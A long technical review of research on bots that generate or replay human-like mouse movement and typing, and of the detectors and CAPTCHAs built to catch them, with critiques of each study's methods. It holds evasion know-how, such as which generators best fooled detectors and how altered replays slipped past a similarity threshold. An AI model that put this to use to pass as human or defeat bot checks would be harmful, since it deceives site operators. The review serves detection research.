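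Short movements were harder to classify because they leave less room for acceleration and correction. For curved paths, accuracy with neuromotor features was 88% to 94% on the three shortest of the eight movements.

The GAN's movements looked human to the researchers, yet the neuromotor detector caught them more reliably than it caught parabolas. Acien and colleagues suggested that GANs leave their own patterns in what they generate. That fits Arjovsky and Bottou's experiment, in which a newly trained discriminator easily identified very good generated images. The task may also have made detection easier, because the human cursor traveled between the same eight buttons every time. Human displacements therefore clustered around a few values, and a GAN with no target as input had no way to aim for those buttons exactly. Displacement is one of the six basic measures with which the forest reached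 99.8%. That clue would be missing on a website with buttons in many places.

### Why researchers generate movements to train detectors

Websites have plenty of human sessions but few reliably labeled examples of advanced bots. Acien and colleagues proposed filling this gap with generated movements, which can serve as both training data and a demanding test for detectors. They argued that more realistic training examples produce a stronger detector. They also argued that earlier researchers had used machine learning mostly to defeat CAPTCHAs, and that the same methods could strengthen the defense.

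The test compared two versions of a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that fits a boundary around or between groups of samples. One was trained only on human movements and flagged anything outside their usual range. The other was trained on human movements and all ten kinds of bot. Adding the bots to the training data raised accuracy from 66.3% to 96.6% with the six basic measures, from 64.4% to 89.8% with the neuromotor features, and from about 60% to 98.2% with both sets. The version with 98.2% accuracy made about 95% fewer errors than the best version trained only on human movements.

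Adding features made the classifier worse when it was trained only on human samples and better when it was also trained on bot samples. This may be because every person is unusual in some respect, so a boundary around human samples gets looser as features are added. A classifier also trained on bot samples can learn which features matter.

The experiment probably overstates the benefit of generated examples. It changed the type of SVM along with the training data, so the gain doesn't come from the examples alone. The test bots also came from the same ten generators as the training bots, which is the most favorable case for a defender.

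Acien and colleagues also tested the discriminators of four GANs, which had trained only on human movements and GAN output, on the function-based movements. The largest network classified 89.9% of these correctly, compared with about 98% for a network of the same design that had trained on them. Two smaller ones reached 74% and 81%, and the smallest reached 57%, not far above guessing. Training on one generator can therefore help against another, but on this evidence the benefit varies greatly between networks. Three of the four discriminators still classified at least 97% of samples correctly when the bot movements came from their own GAN, so those generators rarely fooled the discriminators they had trained against.

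Kovács and Antal took the opposite approach to training. They reasoned that there are too many ways to imitate human cursor movement to collect examples of them all, so a detector should learn only what human movement is like and flag whatever departs from it. Such a detector cannot become too specialized in known bots, but it has no examples of bot movement to show which departures matter.

### SapiAgent and detectors trained only on people

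SapiAgent comes from the same university as Kovács and Antal's detectors, and both use SapiMouse, a dataset of mouse movements from 120 people. The participants, staff and students aged 18 to 53, played a web game on their own computers. Shapes appeared at random places on the screen, and players had to move the cursor to each one and click, double-click or drag it. They completed as many of these tasks as they could in a three-minute session and a one-minute session. Antal and colleagues reported that SapiAgent's movements were more realistic than those generated by Bézier curves or conventional autoencoders.

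Kovács and Antal tested that claim with four anomaly detectors, which learn what normal samples look like and score how far a new sample departs from them. They trained the detectors on 18,308 human movements from the longer sessions, then tested them on 5,919 human movements from the shorter sessions and the same number from each of three generators: a Bézier tool with adjustments to make it more human-like, a GAN designed for time series, and the better of SapiAgent's two autoencoders.

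The best detector compares the density of the data around a sample with the density around its neighbors. When it judged ten movements at a time, its ROC-AUC was 0.96 for the Bézier curves, 0.84 for the GAN and 0.73 for the autoencoder. Another detector, which measures how easily random splits of the data isolate a sample, reached only 0.55 for the autoencoder, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

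Because these scores describe groups of ten movements, single movements must have been harder to judge. If the ten scores in a group were independent and normally distributed, a group ROC-AUC of 0.73 would correspond to about 0.58 for one movement. If the scores were correlated, the figure for one movement would be higher.

Two choices in the test favored the generators. For the Bézier curves and the autoencoder, Kovács and Antal copied each generated movement's start, end and number of points from a human movement. At a steady sampling rate, the number of points determines the duration, so the generated movements had a realistic relation between time and distance. The 29 features also came from positions alone, whereas a website that records the time of each event could also check for irregular timing.

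A detector trained only on human data can also fail because it measures too few features. In *Generating Human-like Motion to Defeat Interaction-Based CAPTCHAs* (2022), a classifier with two features accepted 89.25% of 10,000 generated paths as human. It accepted about 91% of human paths, so its balanced accuracy was about 51%, barely better than guessing.

### DMTG

DMTG, short for Diffusion-based Mouse Trajectory Generator, gives its user control over how winding a movement is. Liu and colleagues describe two useless extremes: random points scattered between start and target, and a straight line. Their diffusion process moves from the first toward the second, and the program stops it partway. To choose the stopping point, it uses the ratio

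α = path length / displacement

which is the reciprocal of efficiency. A 540-pixel path between points 500 pixels apart has a ratio of 1.08. Training penalizes the network when the ratio of its output differs from the requested one.

Liu and colleagues call the method entropy-controlled because they treat path length as a substitute for entropy. For points scattered around the midpoint in a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, the entropy is

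H = ½ log[(2πe)² |Σ|]

where |Σ| is the determinant, a measure of the area over which the points spread. They argue that the logarithm of path length equals H plus a constant. That cannot be exactly right. If every distance doubles, path length doubles too, so its logarithm rises by log 2, whereas H rises by log 4. Longer paths do still go with higher entropy when the number of points is fixed. But H ignores the order in which the cursor visits the points, which matters a great deal for a movement. In practice the program controls length, not entropy.

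For the detection tests, Liu and colleagues compared DMTG with five other generators. Two were learned: the GAN from BeCAPTCHA-Mouse, and SapiAgent. The others were Bézier curves, straight lines with evenly spaced points, and Ghost-cursor, a heuristic generator that adjusts the cursor's speed according to Fitts' law. The researchers trained ten classifiers, which they call discriminators. Four were decision trees or combinations of trees, and six were neural networks. In separate tests, they trained each classifier on human movements and the output of either a single generator or all six together, using 70% of the samples for training and 30% for testing.

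With separate training, the ten classifiers correctly identified 87% to 92% of samples when DMTG was the bot. XGBoost was the most accurate, reaching 92% for DMTG, 96% for Ghost-cursor, and nearly 99% or more for every other generator. Average accuracy across the classifiers was 4.75 to 9.73 percentage points lower for DMTG than for the other generators.

Joint training widened the gap, with accuracy falling to around 80% for DMTG but staying near 90% for Ghost-cursor and 95% for the others. Liu and colleagues therefore expected DMTG to do better on live sites, where a detector has to deal with many kinds of bot at once. A site could instead run a separate detector for each known generator, but six detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of people could together flag as many as 6%. Both training conditions included DMTG's output, so neither measures how well a detector would do against DMTG without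 having seen it.

An accuracy of 92% is still far above guessing, and it implies a total variation distance of at least 0.84 between DMTG's movements and human ones. But it is too low for a site that judges single movements, because a detector that errs equally often on human and generated movements would wrongly flag about 8% of the human ones.

Liu and colleagues also reported each generator's Jensen–Shannon divergence from human movement, where a lower value means greater similarity. It was 0.30 for DMTG, 0.36 for Ghost-cursor, 0.59 for the GAN and 0.63 for SapiAgent. Before calculating these values, they reduced each movement to a single point with t-SNE, a method for displaying complex data on a simple plot. A divergence of 0.30 nats between the original movements would limit balanced accuracy to about 89%, and the limit would be lower if the unit were bits. Since XGBoost reached 92%,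 the reduction must have discarded differences that the classifier could use. The divergences can rank the generators on the plot, but they are weak evidence of how detectable the generators are.

The plots show more about how the two best generators failed. At least in the properties that the plots retain, Ghost-cursor's movements overlapped with human ones but varied too little, clustering at one end of the human range. DMTG's varied too much, covering the whole range and extending beyond it on all sides.

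Liu and colleagues attributed DMTG's success to its acceleration patterns. People accelerate differently when they push the mouse away to move the cursor up than when they pull it back to move it down. The GAN did not reproduce this difference. The researchers concluded that, among the generators with random output, only DMTG captured the human pattern. They did not test a version of DMTG without this property, so its contribution to the lower accuracy is unknown. They also claimed near-human pass rates on commercial CAPTCHAs but published no figures.

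### Why the studies rank generators differently

Kovács and Antal found SapiAgent's autoencoder the hardest to detect of their three generators, while Liu and colleagues found SapiAgent easier to detect than straight-line movement. The table shows the results of three studies. The measures and data differ between columns, so only the order within a column is meaningful.

| Generator | Acien and colleagues: accuracy, one movement, trained on the attack | Kovács and Antal: ROC-AUC, ten movements, trained only on people | Liu and colleagues: XGBoost accuracy, one movement, trained on the attack |
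|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 99.7–99.9% | – | 98.7% |
| Curves | 98.0–99.0% | 0.96 | 96.1–98.7% |
| GAN | 99.7% | 0.84 | Over 99.9% |
| Autoencoder (SapiAgent) | – | 0.73 | Over 99.9% |
| Diffusion (DMTG) | – | – | 91.9% |

The difference in training probably explains much of the reversal. A detector trained only on human movement measures how unusual a movement is overall, and SapiAgent's jagged paths are less unusual than smooth Bézier curves. A classifier trained on SapiAgent's output can learn any small flaw that recurs in it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, SapiAgent jittered where its output should have stayed fixed, exceeded the requested length and slightly missed its starting point. Flaws like these can come from the way a program prepares and pads its data, and they may have little to do with how human the movement looks. The results for GANs fit this explanation. GAN movements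 were among the easiest to detect in both studies that trained classifiers on the attack, but Kovács and Antal's best detector identified them less reliably than Bézier curves, although that test used a different GAN.

A low score from a detector trained only on human movement means that the generator's output doesn't look unusual, which may be all an attacker needs against a site that has never seen it. If a classifier trained on the attack scores high, a site can recognize the generator once it has collected enough of its output. Acien and colleagues found that classifiers based on calculated features needed as few as 500 training samples to reach their best accuracy, while recurrent neural networks, which read the raw positions, needed at least 2,000.

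The human data differ as well. Acien and colleagues used 200 points per second, while SapiMouse recorded about 60. A half-second movement therefore has about 100 points in one study and 30 in the other, which changes any feature that depends on steps between points. For the DMTG study, Liu and colleagues combined SapiMouse with traces that people made while annotating pictures, and drew a million human samples from the two. Kovács and Antal counted only about 24,000 movements in SapiMouse, so most of the distinct human traces in the DMTG study presumably came from annotation, where people may have no button to hit.

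None of these samples closely resembles a visitor to an unfamiliar website. The 58 people in BeCAPTCHA-Mouse had practiced the same eight movements hundreds of times, and the SapiMouse players were working against the clock. The researchers also didn't test their detectors on new people. Acien and colleagues split the movements at random, so the same 58 people appeared in training and testing, and Kovács and Antal tested on later movements by the people they had trained on. The reported accuracies therefore don't show how often a detector would flag a person who was not in its training data.

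The classifiers in these comparisons also received finished lists of positions, without the delivery artifacts or pauses between actions that detectors could use in the later tests of generated movement inside AI agents. A real site might therefore detect more bots than these accuracies suggest, but it might also flag more people. Acien and colleagues used only mouse recordings and left trackpads to future work, and a classifier trained without trackpad movement may well misclassify it as a bot's.

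## Laboratory tests of generated typing

A typing generator has to imitate the irregularities of human typing and still produce exactly the right text, because one wrong character can make an email address or password invalid. Mouse movement is less constrained, since a cursor can reach a button by many paths. People seldom press each key once and in order. They make mistakes and delete them, press one key before releasing the previous one, and pause over a difficult word or while they plan the next phrase.

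For a text w, typing involves a sequence of keys k and a list of times t:

P(k, t | w) = P(k | w) · P(t | k, w)

P(k | w) is the probability that a typist produces the text with a particular sequence of keys. Someone typing "the" may press *t*, *h*, *e*, or *t*, *e*, Backspace, *h*, *e*. Both sequences leave the same word in the field, but the slip adds two keystrokes and probably a pause before Backspace. P(t | k, w) is the probability of the keystroke times, given the keys and the text. A bot that presses only the correct keys can still stand out over a long text, even with perfectly human timing, because it never corrects anything.

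Keystroke timing varies even between typings of the same word. *Robustness of keystroke-dynamics based biometrics against synthetic forgeries* (Stefan, Shu and Yao, 2012) reports measurements from six typings of the word "bot". The total time ranges from 278 to 410 milliseconds, and the gap between pressing *b* and *o* ranges from 107 to 227 milliseconds.

### How generators choose the times

Most generators take the key sequence as given and produce only timings. The simplest draw each hold time (how long a key is pressed) and flight time (the gap before the next key) independently from a distribution fitted to many people. The output matches the population's distribution of timings but mixes fast and slow typists within a single text. A detector can recognize this mixture, as it can a session of mixed cursor movements.

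A per-user distribution avoids mixing different people's timings because the program draws all the times for one text from one person's recordings. But each person may have supplied few samples, and independent draws still lose the order of fast and slow keystrokes.

Hidden-state models restore some of that order. They assume that a typist moves between a few unobserved states, such as typing fluently and pausing to think, and that each state has its own distribution of times:

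p(t₁, …, tₙ) = Σ Π a(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) · f(tᵢ | sᵢ)

Here a(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) is the probability of moving from one state to the next, f(tᵢ | sᵢ) is the distribution of times in state sᵢ, and the sum covers every possible sequence of states. If a typist in the fluent state has a 95% chance of staying in it at each key, fluent runs last 20 keystrokes on average, and the slow keystrokes fall between these runs instead of being scattered at random.

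In *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk*, Lotto, Marchiori and Conti (2026) trace how these methods developed. In 2015 Monaco, Ali and Tappert combined hidden states with log-normal distributions to capture how thinking affects typing. Their model generated the latencies of key presses, not the keys. In 2019 Migdal and Rosenberger found that heavy-tailed timing distributions, which allow more very long pauses than a normal distribution does, could fit recorded typing better. González and colleagues (2022) made each key's timing depend on several preceding keys, so that an *e* after "th" gets a time typical of that context. Their method also supplies only timings for existing text.

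Neural generators learn such dependencies from recordings. Acien, Morales and colleagues (2025) built KeyGAN, a GAN that produces timing features for research on signs of Parkinson's disease in typing. *Detecting Web Bots via Keystroke Dynamics* (See, Westphal and colleagues, 2024) used a diffusion model whose output depends on the key. Fischer, a coauthor, reports in *Paper accepted at IFIP SEC'24* (2024) that classifiers improved after retraining on this output, and that they lost little accuracy when they received only the timings and not the identity of the keys. By contrast, the generator in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) produces both the key events, including errors, and their timing.

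### A CAPTCHA that scores typing rhythm

The dissertation *Emerging Threats to Online Security* (See, 2025) argues that behavioral detectors are often designed on the assumption that attackers are weak, particularly when they rely on mouse or keyboard input. The CAPTCHA in *A Hybrid CAPTCHA Combining Generative AI with Keystroke Dynamics* (Aghaei Nia, 2025) is a clear example. A language model writes an easy question, such as the color of a clear sky, and the visitor types the answer. A script records the time of each key press and calculates the total duration and the mean and standard deviation of the intervals between presses. The system accepts a correct answer if the visitor did not paste it, took long enough and typed with enough variation in timing.

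Fifteen volunteers each solved three challenges. They passed 87% of the challenges on the first attempt and the rest on the second. Typing errors were the main cause of failure. Two bots made 50 attempts each and never passed. One pasted the answer, and the other typed it with the same delay before every character, so the standard deviation of its delays was close to zero.

These results provide no evidence about bots that imitate people. Any variation in a program's delays raises the standard deviation, whatever pattern the delays follow, and Aghaei Nia concedes that detecting such a bot would require a better classifier. Short answers also contain too few intervals for a reliable estimate of variation. "Blue" has three, and "8" has none. The evidence on people is also limited, because even if the 45 human trials were independent, the absence of a lasting rejection would be compatible with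 a true rejection rate of up to about 6%.

### BeCAPTCHA-Type

*BeCAPTCHA-Type* (DeAlcala, Morales and colleagues, 2023) was a much larger test and used generators that imitate human timing. It drew on a public collection of 136 million keystrokes from 168,000 people, about 800 per person. Each participant memorized 15 sentences, one at a time, and typed each as fast as possible on their own keyboard. The recordings therefore contain few of the pauses people make while composing text, and a detector trained on them might misjudge such pauses.

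DeAlcala and colleagues compared three generators, all of which copied the key sequence from a human sample and replaced only the times. This kept a classifier from recognizing bots by their text, but it also meant that the generators did not have to predict where a person would make a mistake.

**The universal model** drew times from distributions for the whole population. To estimate a distribution, the researchers used kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve K on each of N recorded values fⱼ and averages them:

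F(x) = (1/N) Σ K(x − fⱼ)

The program drew hold times and flight times independently and added them up to obtain the moment of each press and release.

**The user-dependent model** worked the same way but had separate distributions for each person. It preserved a typist's general speed and variability. Like the universal model, it ignored which key the typist was pressing.

**The generative neural network** received a key and calculated the parameters of a distribution, such as a mean and a spread, from which the program then drew a time. If a network learns by minimizing squared error, it gives every *e* the same average hold time, much as an autoencoder can average different cursor paths into a straight line. DeAlcala and colleagues instead minimized

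Loss = −log p(x | parameters)

which rewards the network for giving high probability to the times that people actually produced, including their variation. There was too little data per person to train a separate network for each typist, so this generator matched times to keys but mixed typists.

The researchers trained four classifiers on human and generated samples: an SVM, a random forest, a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier and an LSTM, a recurrent neural network that reads the keystrokes in order. The training samples came from 20, 100 or 500 people, with 15 human and 15 generated samples for each. The test set had 15,000 samples, half of them human, and none of the people in it were in the training data. The table shows error rates, rounded to whole percentages, for classifiers that were trained and tested on the same generator and received only timings.

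| Generator | People in training | Random forest | SVM | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 20 | 6% | 11% | 47% |
| Universal | 100 | 2% | 3% | 24% |
| Universal | 500 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| User-dependent | 20 | 13% | 21% | 50% |
| User-dependent | 100 | 8% | 17% | 49% |
| User-dependent | 500 | 6% | 7% | 7% |
| Neural network | 20 | 5% | 12% | 47% |
| Neural network | 100 | 2% | 3% | 31% |
| Neural network | 500 | 1% | 1% | 0% |

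The user-dependent model was the hardest to detect. Keeping one person's rhythm throughout a text helped a generator more than matching the timing to each key, which made almost no difference to the random forest. But because the user-dependent model ignored the keys, its text was easier to detect when the LSTM also received the identity of each key. The LSTM's error rate with 500 people then fell from 7% to 1%.

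Naive Bayes misclassified 30% to 37% of samples, regardless of how much training data it had. It scores each timing value separately and ignores the relations between values, as did Jin and colleagues' comparison of histograms. The generators had come fairly close to human timing on individual values, but the other classifiers could also use the relations between them.

DeAlcala and colleagues also trained an SVM only on human samples. Its accuracy was 43% to 56%, about the same as guessing, and they took this as a sign that the generated typing was realistic. But an ordinary SVM trained on both human and generated typing separated the same samples with up to 100% accuracy, so the poor result reflects the limits of the human-only detector more than the realism of the typing.

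DeAlcala and colleagues truncated longer samples to 30 keystrokes and discarded shorter ones, so their error rates do not show how detection changes with text length.

### Detecting a typing generator for the first time

Accuracy changed sharply when classifiers were tested on a different generator from the one used in training. A random forest trained on the universal model and tested on the neural network misclassified 16% of samples with 20 people in the training data, 32% with 100 and 49% with 500. Its errors rose with more data probably because it learned the universal model's flaws in finer detail. The LSTM's error rate fell from 52% to 34% to 1% over the same training sizes. When trained on the neural network and tested on the universal model, both classifiers improved with more data, with the forest reaching an error rate of 6% and the LSTM 0%.

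The LSTM's success suggests that it detected something the two generators shared, possibly that both mixed typists within a single text. The user-dependent model does not mix typists, but the researchers left it out of this test to compare generators that use no personal data. It is therefore unknown whether the LSTM would have recognized that model, their most evasive generator, without training on it.

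### Keystroke injection by USB devices

Lotto and colleagues studied transfer between many more generators, using the case of malicious USB devices that present themselves to a computer as keyboards and type commands. Criminals have mailed such devices to employees of transport, insurance and defense firms. Existing defenses look for unusually fast or regular typing, so an attacker can evade them by slowing down or varying the delays. The detector has to accept people whose typing it has no record of, as on a website with new visitors.

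The human data were 18,816 typing sessions that González and colleagues gathered from three collections. Lotto and colleagues kept the keys of each session and replaced the hold and flight times. The classifiers received only the times, which keeps what people type private.

The researchers defined three levels of attacker. A naive attacker draws keystroke times at random or recombines recorded ones. A statistical attacker uses recordings of the same typist to make each keystroke's timing depend on the preceding keys. An adaptive attacker trains a GAN on human timing. The attacker controls every keystroke's timing but does not know the detector's parameters.

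Given 70 keystrokes, random forests trained and tested on the same generator had a ROC-AUC above 0.9 in every case. Detectors transferred well between generators that worked in similar ways, such as three that drew independent random times, but often failed on generators built differently. Lotto and colleagues therefore trained a forest on a mixture of four generators. About 70% of the generated samples came from a statistical generator based on histograms and 20% from one that chose each recorded pair of times according to the pair before it. The rest came from a GAN and a generator that used average times.

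| How the attacker chooses times | ROC-AUC of the forest trained on the mixture |
|---|---|
| Independent random values within the human range | Over 0.9 |
| Recorded pairs of hold and flight time, drawn at random from all typists | 0.714 |
| Recorded pairs that followed similar timing | 0.712 |
| Average times for the same preceding keys | 0.887 |
| Other statistical generators | Over 0.9 |
| GANs | Over 0.9 |

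The most evasive generators in this test were two of the simplest. Lotto and colleagues concluded that a more sophisticated generator is not necessarily harder to detect, and that defenders should train detectors on different kinds of generator instead of collecting every version of one kind. They suggested that the GANs imitated only a narrow part of human timing. Detectors trained on histogram generators recognized the GANs with a ROC-AUC above 0.9, but those trained on GANs did not reliably recognize simpler attacks.

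More varied training did not always help either. The forest trained on the mixture detected the generator that drew recorded pairs according to previous timing less well than a forest trained on that generator alone. Under the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for single cursor movements, a detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.71 catches about 6% of the generated samples at a false-positive rate of 1%, and one with a ROC-AUC of 0.9 catches about 30%.

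The way the researchers prepared the data may explain part of the ranking. They set negative times in the statistical generators' output to zero, and their GANs could produce only positive times, so neither kind of generated typing could contain overlapping keys. If the human sessions kept their overlaps, a detector could have used that difference, but the generators that drew recorded pairs would have reproduced the overlaps.

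### New users and the length of the text

The detectors in this study need no recordings of the person at the keyboard, but they may not have been tested on new people. Lotto and colleagues divided the data by session, with 15,053 for training and 3,763 for testing, and kept each human session in the same set as its generated versions. The same typist could still have appeared in both sets in different sessions. BeCAPTCHA-Type kept the people in the two sets separate, so it provides better evidence about new typists, though only for samples typed from memory at full speed.

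Lotto and colleagues varied the number of keystrokes given to the detector. Performance rose quickly from 10 keystrokes to 70 and mostly leveled off between 70 and 100. Longer samples helped mainly against the generators that were hardest to detect. One would expect performance to level off if keystrokes by the same typist are correlated.

If a detector waits until the seventieth keystroke to gather more evidence, a malicious device may already have entered a complete command. On websites, many visits contain too little typing to provide that much evidence. An email address of 25 characters and a password of 12 give 37 keystrokes, and a browser that fills in saved passwords gives fewer. The study also measured delay only in keystrokes. Lotto and colleagues did not send the generated input through a real USB device, whose hardware could alter the timing and either add signs of automation or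 hide them.

### Forging one person and passing as anyone

Much of the research on generated typing concerns programs that try to pass as one particular person rather than as any human. Some systems authenticate users by their typing rhythm as well as a password. These systems are meant to reject everyone except the account holder, including honest strangers, whose rejection would be a false positive for a website that only needs to keep out bots.

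Stefan and colleagues tested this kind of authentication with 20 users. Their system, TUBA ("Telling hUman and Bot Apart"), learned the typing rhythm of a computer's owner and checked whether later typing matched it. Participants typed a set of strings, including web addresses and a password, 35 times each, and the program ignored any attempt with a mistake. TUBA reliably rejected two bots that generated timings with first-order Markov chains, in which each value depends on the one before.

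That result holds only for attackers without recordings of the owner, because the bots used other people's data. It does not show that the typing looked artificial, since even a perfect copy of one participant's rhythm should fail when submitted as another participant's.

Successful impersonation is just as hard to interpret. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Network for keystroke presentation attack* (2022) reports a test of its generator, KeyGAN, against TypeNet, a neural network that predicts whether two typing samples come from the same person. TypeNet matched KeyGAN's samples to the real typing of the target, "Alice", in about 95% of comparisons and distinguished them from other people's typing about as reliably. KeyGAN was also more successful against TypeNet than a generator that drew keystroke times from a normal distribution.

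TypeNet's task is to tell people apart, and nothing in that task requires it to learn what distinguishes people from programs. If an authentication system compared only average hold times, and Alice's average were 100 milliseconds, a program that held every key for exactly 100 milliseconds would pass as Alice, although no person types so evenly. TypeNet uses far more information than this, but it could still miss a trait that all human typists share. For this reason, González and colleagues added a second detector that looks for forgeries whose timing distributions are too smooth.

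An attacker who only needs to pass as human also has more options than one impersonating a particular person. Lotto and colleagues point out that any timing the detector accepts will do, so the attacker needs no recordings of a victim and can choose the typing style that is easiest to imitate. Their results show how much the two tasks can differ. The statistical generators used each typist's own recordings, which helps with impersonation, but the mixed detector still caught most of them. The generator that drew pairs of times from all typists would imitate any one person poorly, yet it was among the hardest to detect.

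## Tests with recorded human input played back

Some of the typing that Lotto and colleagues found hardest to detect came from programs that rearranged recorded keystroke times. Replay keeps the whole recording intact. If a program plays back a person's cursor movement to a button once, exactly, on the same page and the same kind of device, the replayed trace comes from the human distribution. The total variation distance between the distributions of replayed and human traces is then zero, so a classifier that judges only that trace can do no better than guess. A generator trained on recordings can at best equal this result, which makes replay an upper limit for imitating a single movement.

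Typing reaches the same limit only when the text is fixed. *Securing keystroke dynamics from replay attacks* points out that an attacker who intercepts someone's typing during a login can replay it unchanged or with minor changes. The recording can be reused as long as the password stays the same, but a new comment needs new typing.

### What a recording gets wrong

The limit applies to a movement used only once, but an attacker usually wants many sessions from a few recordings. When a movement is reused, a site can search for an earlier copy instead of judging how human the movement looks.

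A recording is also specific to a particular page and target. If a new banner pushes a button down by 60 pixels, an unchanged replay clicks where the button used to be. A program can stretch the recording to reach the new position, but that distorts its timing, as it did for the matched swipes that Zhu and colleagues tested.

For longer sessions, an attacker can join pieces of several human recordings, but the cursor's speed and direction may change abruptly at the joins. Suppose one piece ends with the cursor moving at 900 pixels per second and the next begins at 200. If the browser reports a position every 8 milliseconds, the speed drops by 700 pixels per second between two reports. Joining the pieces where the cursor is at rest avoids this jump, but the program still has to supply the pauses, and pieces from different people mix fast and slow habits within one session.

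### Dynamic time warping

To find copies, a site needs a measure of similarity that tolerates small delays. Dynamic time warping (DTW) compares two sequences after stretching the time axis of each to align them as closely as possible. For sequences a and b, it fills in a grid of costs:

D(i, j) = |aᵢ − bⱼ| + min[D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1), D(i − 1, j − 1)]

D(i, j) is the lowest total cost of aligning the first i points of a with the first j points of b. The three options inside the brackets let one point match several points in the other sequence.

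Suppose a recorded cursor passes through the horizontal positions 0, 10, 20 and 30, and a replay stalls briefly, giving 0, 10, 10, 20 and 30. In a point-by-point comparison, the replay's third and fourth readings are each 10 pixels off, and the fifth has no corresponding reading. Dynamic time warping (DTW) matches both of the replay's 10s to the single 10 in the original, so the distance is zero. If another person's movement gives 0, 12, 20 and 33, its DTW distance from the original is 2 + 3 = 5.

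DTW allows for differences in timing, so it can match a replay to the original even when the replay runs slower. But it can also make two people's movements look like copies if they follow the same straight line at different speeds. It therefore works better on long sessions with several targets than on one short movement. It is also slow. Comparing two sessions of 1,000 points each takes a million steps, so checking one new session against 10,000 stored ones takes 10 billion.

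### How alike a person's repeat visits are

Comparing a new session with stored ones can reliably detect replay only if honest visitors do not produce near-copies of earlier sessions. On news, banking and gaming sites, the same people often return and do the same things. In *Machine Learning-Based Defences Against Advanced ‘Session-Replay’ Web Bots*, a dissertation at York University in Toronto, Sadeghpour (2023) criticized earlier work on replay for assuming that visitors do not repeat their behavior in this way.

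To measure human repetition, Sadeghpour and Vlajic, in *ReMouse*, collected mouse data from 100 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers of mixed nationality who used different devices. Mechanical Turk is a marketplace for short paid tasks. Each participant spent ten minutes repeatedly playing a simple six-step web game that required left clicks, right clicks and dragging. Each round counted as one session.

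With practice, players' average time per round fell by more than 90% between the first sessions and the last. Their early cursor paths were also more erratic because they were still working out what to do. A program that replays one recording ten times shows no such improvement, so a site that can link the visits has another possible clue.

Sadeghpour compared sessions with DTW and divided each distance by the time the sessions took, so that long sessions did not automatically look more different. An exact copy would have a distance of zero. The closest two sessions by the same person were 20.4 apart, and the closest two by different people were 21.9 apart. In these data, a threshold below 20 would separate exact copies from all pairs of human sessions.

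The dissertation also concludes that sessions by two different people are never closer than two sessions by the same person, but its own figures contradict this. Among all 100 participants, the closest pair of consecutive sessions by one person had a distance of 64.2, about three times the distance between the closest pair of sessions by different people. DTW distance can therefore detect a copy, but it is a poor way to tell whether two sessions came from the same person.

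### ReBot and its altered replays

Since no suitable replay bot was publicly available, Sadeghpour's group built a prototype called ReBot. It records a person's actions in a browser and repeats them in a real browser window. The replayed paths had a DTW distance of zero from the originals. Average speed matched the original to about 92% for slow movements and 98% for fast ones. Sadeghpour attributed the difference to the program dropping events when a slow movement produced a large number of them.

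ReBot had more trouble with clicks, reproducing only about two-thirds of them on the original game page, which required many in quick succession. The researchers therefore simplified the game so that players moved past four objects and clicked once at the end, and the later detection results come from this easier page. A detector on the original page could have recognized many replays from their missing clicks alone.

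For the detection test, the researchers recruited another 100 Mechanical Turk users. Sadeghpour also acted as the attacker, recording ten sessions over three days and replaying each three times. The first detector converted each path into a picture and used an image-recognition network to extract its features. Only 4 of the 30 replays coincided fully with their originals on the resulting plot. Small differences in a path can change its picture noticeably, and the picture leaves out speed.

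The second detector, ReBotDetector, read each session as a series of events. An autoencoder built from LSTM networks compressed the session into 64 numbers. The detector then compared these lists by cosine similarity:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u and v are the lists for two sessions, and identical lists have a similarity of 1, or 100%. The detector flagged a session only if it was 100% similar to another. Every replay matched the session it came from.

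Because the detector required a perfect match, a replay with small changes could evade it. Sadeghpour next built a version of the bot that bends parts of the recorded path and compared two degrees of randomness. One changed only the cursor's horizontal positions. The other also changed the vertical positions, and its plotted paths were erratic and no longer looked human. Sadeghpour used the milder version to make 30 new replays. None reached 100% similarity with any other session, and all 30 evaded ReBotDetector.

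This result shows that the threshold was fragile, but it is little evidence of how human the altered paths were. The alteration is a heuristic generator applied to a recording. Larger changes make the replay harder to match with its original, but they also replace more of the human movement that made it hard to classify. A detector trained on altered replays can learn to detect the added curves directly. Sadeghpour took this approach next, training an LSTM classifier on labeled human sessions and altered replays. The dissertation also uses a GAN for time series to produce more replay-like sessions, because real examples of such attacks are hard to obtain.

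### Replays from the same site and from elsewhere

ReBot replayed sessions on the page where its operator had recorded them. An attacker may instead have recordings from another site, so the targeted site has no original to compare with the replay. *How Effective Is Mouse Dynamics Against Web Bots?* (2026) tests both kinds of replay, along with generated movement, on data from two purpose-built websites. The defenses it tests against these attacks are machine learning on movement features, DTW comparison with past sessions, and a check of click patterns.

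Machine learning worked best against generated movement. A random forest trained on labeled examples detected all of it. The random forest also detected most replays from the other site, because the tasks on the two sites differed in complexity and people had moved the mouse differently. Unsupervised models, which learn without labeled examples of bots, performed poorly on these replays.

Dynamic time warping was effective against replays of input recorded on the same site, where the stored history could contain the original. The researchers considered it essential for this case. Movement features help little here because the replayed input came from a person doing the right task.

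Checking click patterns was a workable defense against replays from the other site. The check is a fixed rule that needs no training. If a form requires one click in each of three fields and one on a button, a session recorded in a game is likely to have too many clicks or the wrong sequence of them. The rule would not detect a faithful replay of a session recorded on the same form.

The forest apparently caught replays from elsewhere by detecting human movement from the wrong task, so it might also flag an honest visitor who does something unusual, such as wandering around a page while reading. The click rule carries a similar risk if people can complete a form in several ways, such as by moving between fields with the keyboard.

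### Composing attacks from genuine pieces

In *SCRAP*, Solano, Lopez and colleagues (2020) asked whether an attacker gains more from reusing human input or from adversarial machine learning. Their Synthetically Composed Replay Attack (SCRAP) assembles genuine mouse input into a new session to impersonate a user. They compared it with black-box adversarial attacks, which need no access to the classifier's inner workings.

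Khan and colleagues report that SCRAP outperformed the adversarial attacks against all three classifiers they tested: an SVM, a random forest and a deep neural network. Attacks based on knowledge of the problem also transferred better between kinds of classifier. A plausible reason is that an adversarial alteration exploits the boundary one model has learned, while any model trained on human data classifies genuine movement as normal.

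A follow-up paper by López, Solano and colleagues (2023), *Adversarial attacks against mouse- and keyboard-based biometric authentication*, extended the method to typing. The highest reported success rates were 87% for mouse input and 86% for typing. The mouse data came from existing collections, including one in which ten people did their ordinary work over remote desktop connections.

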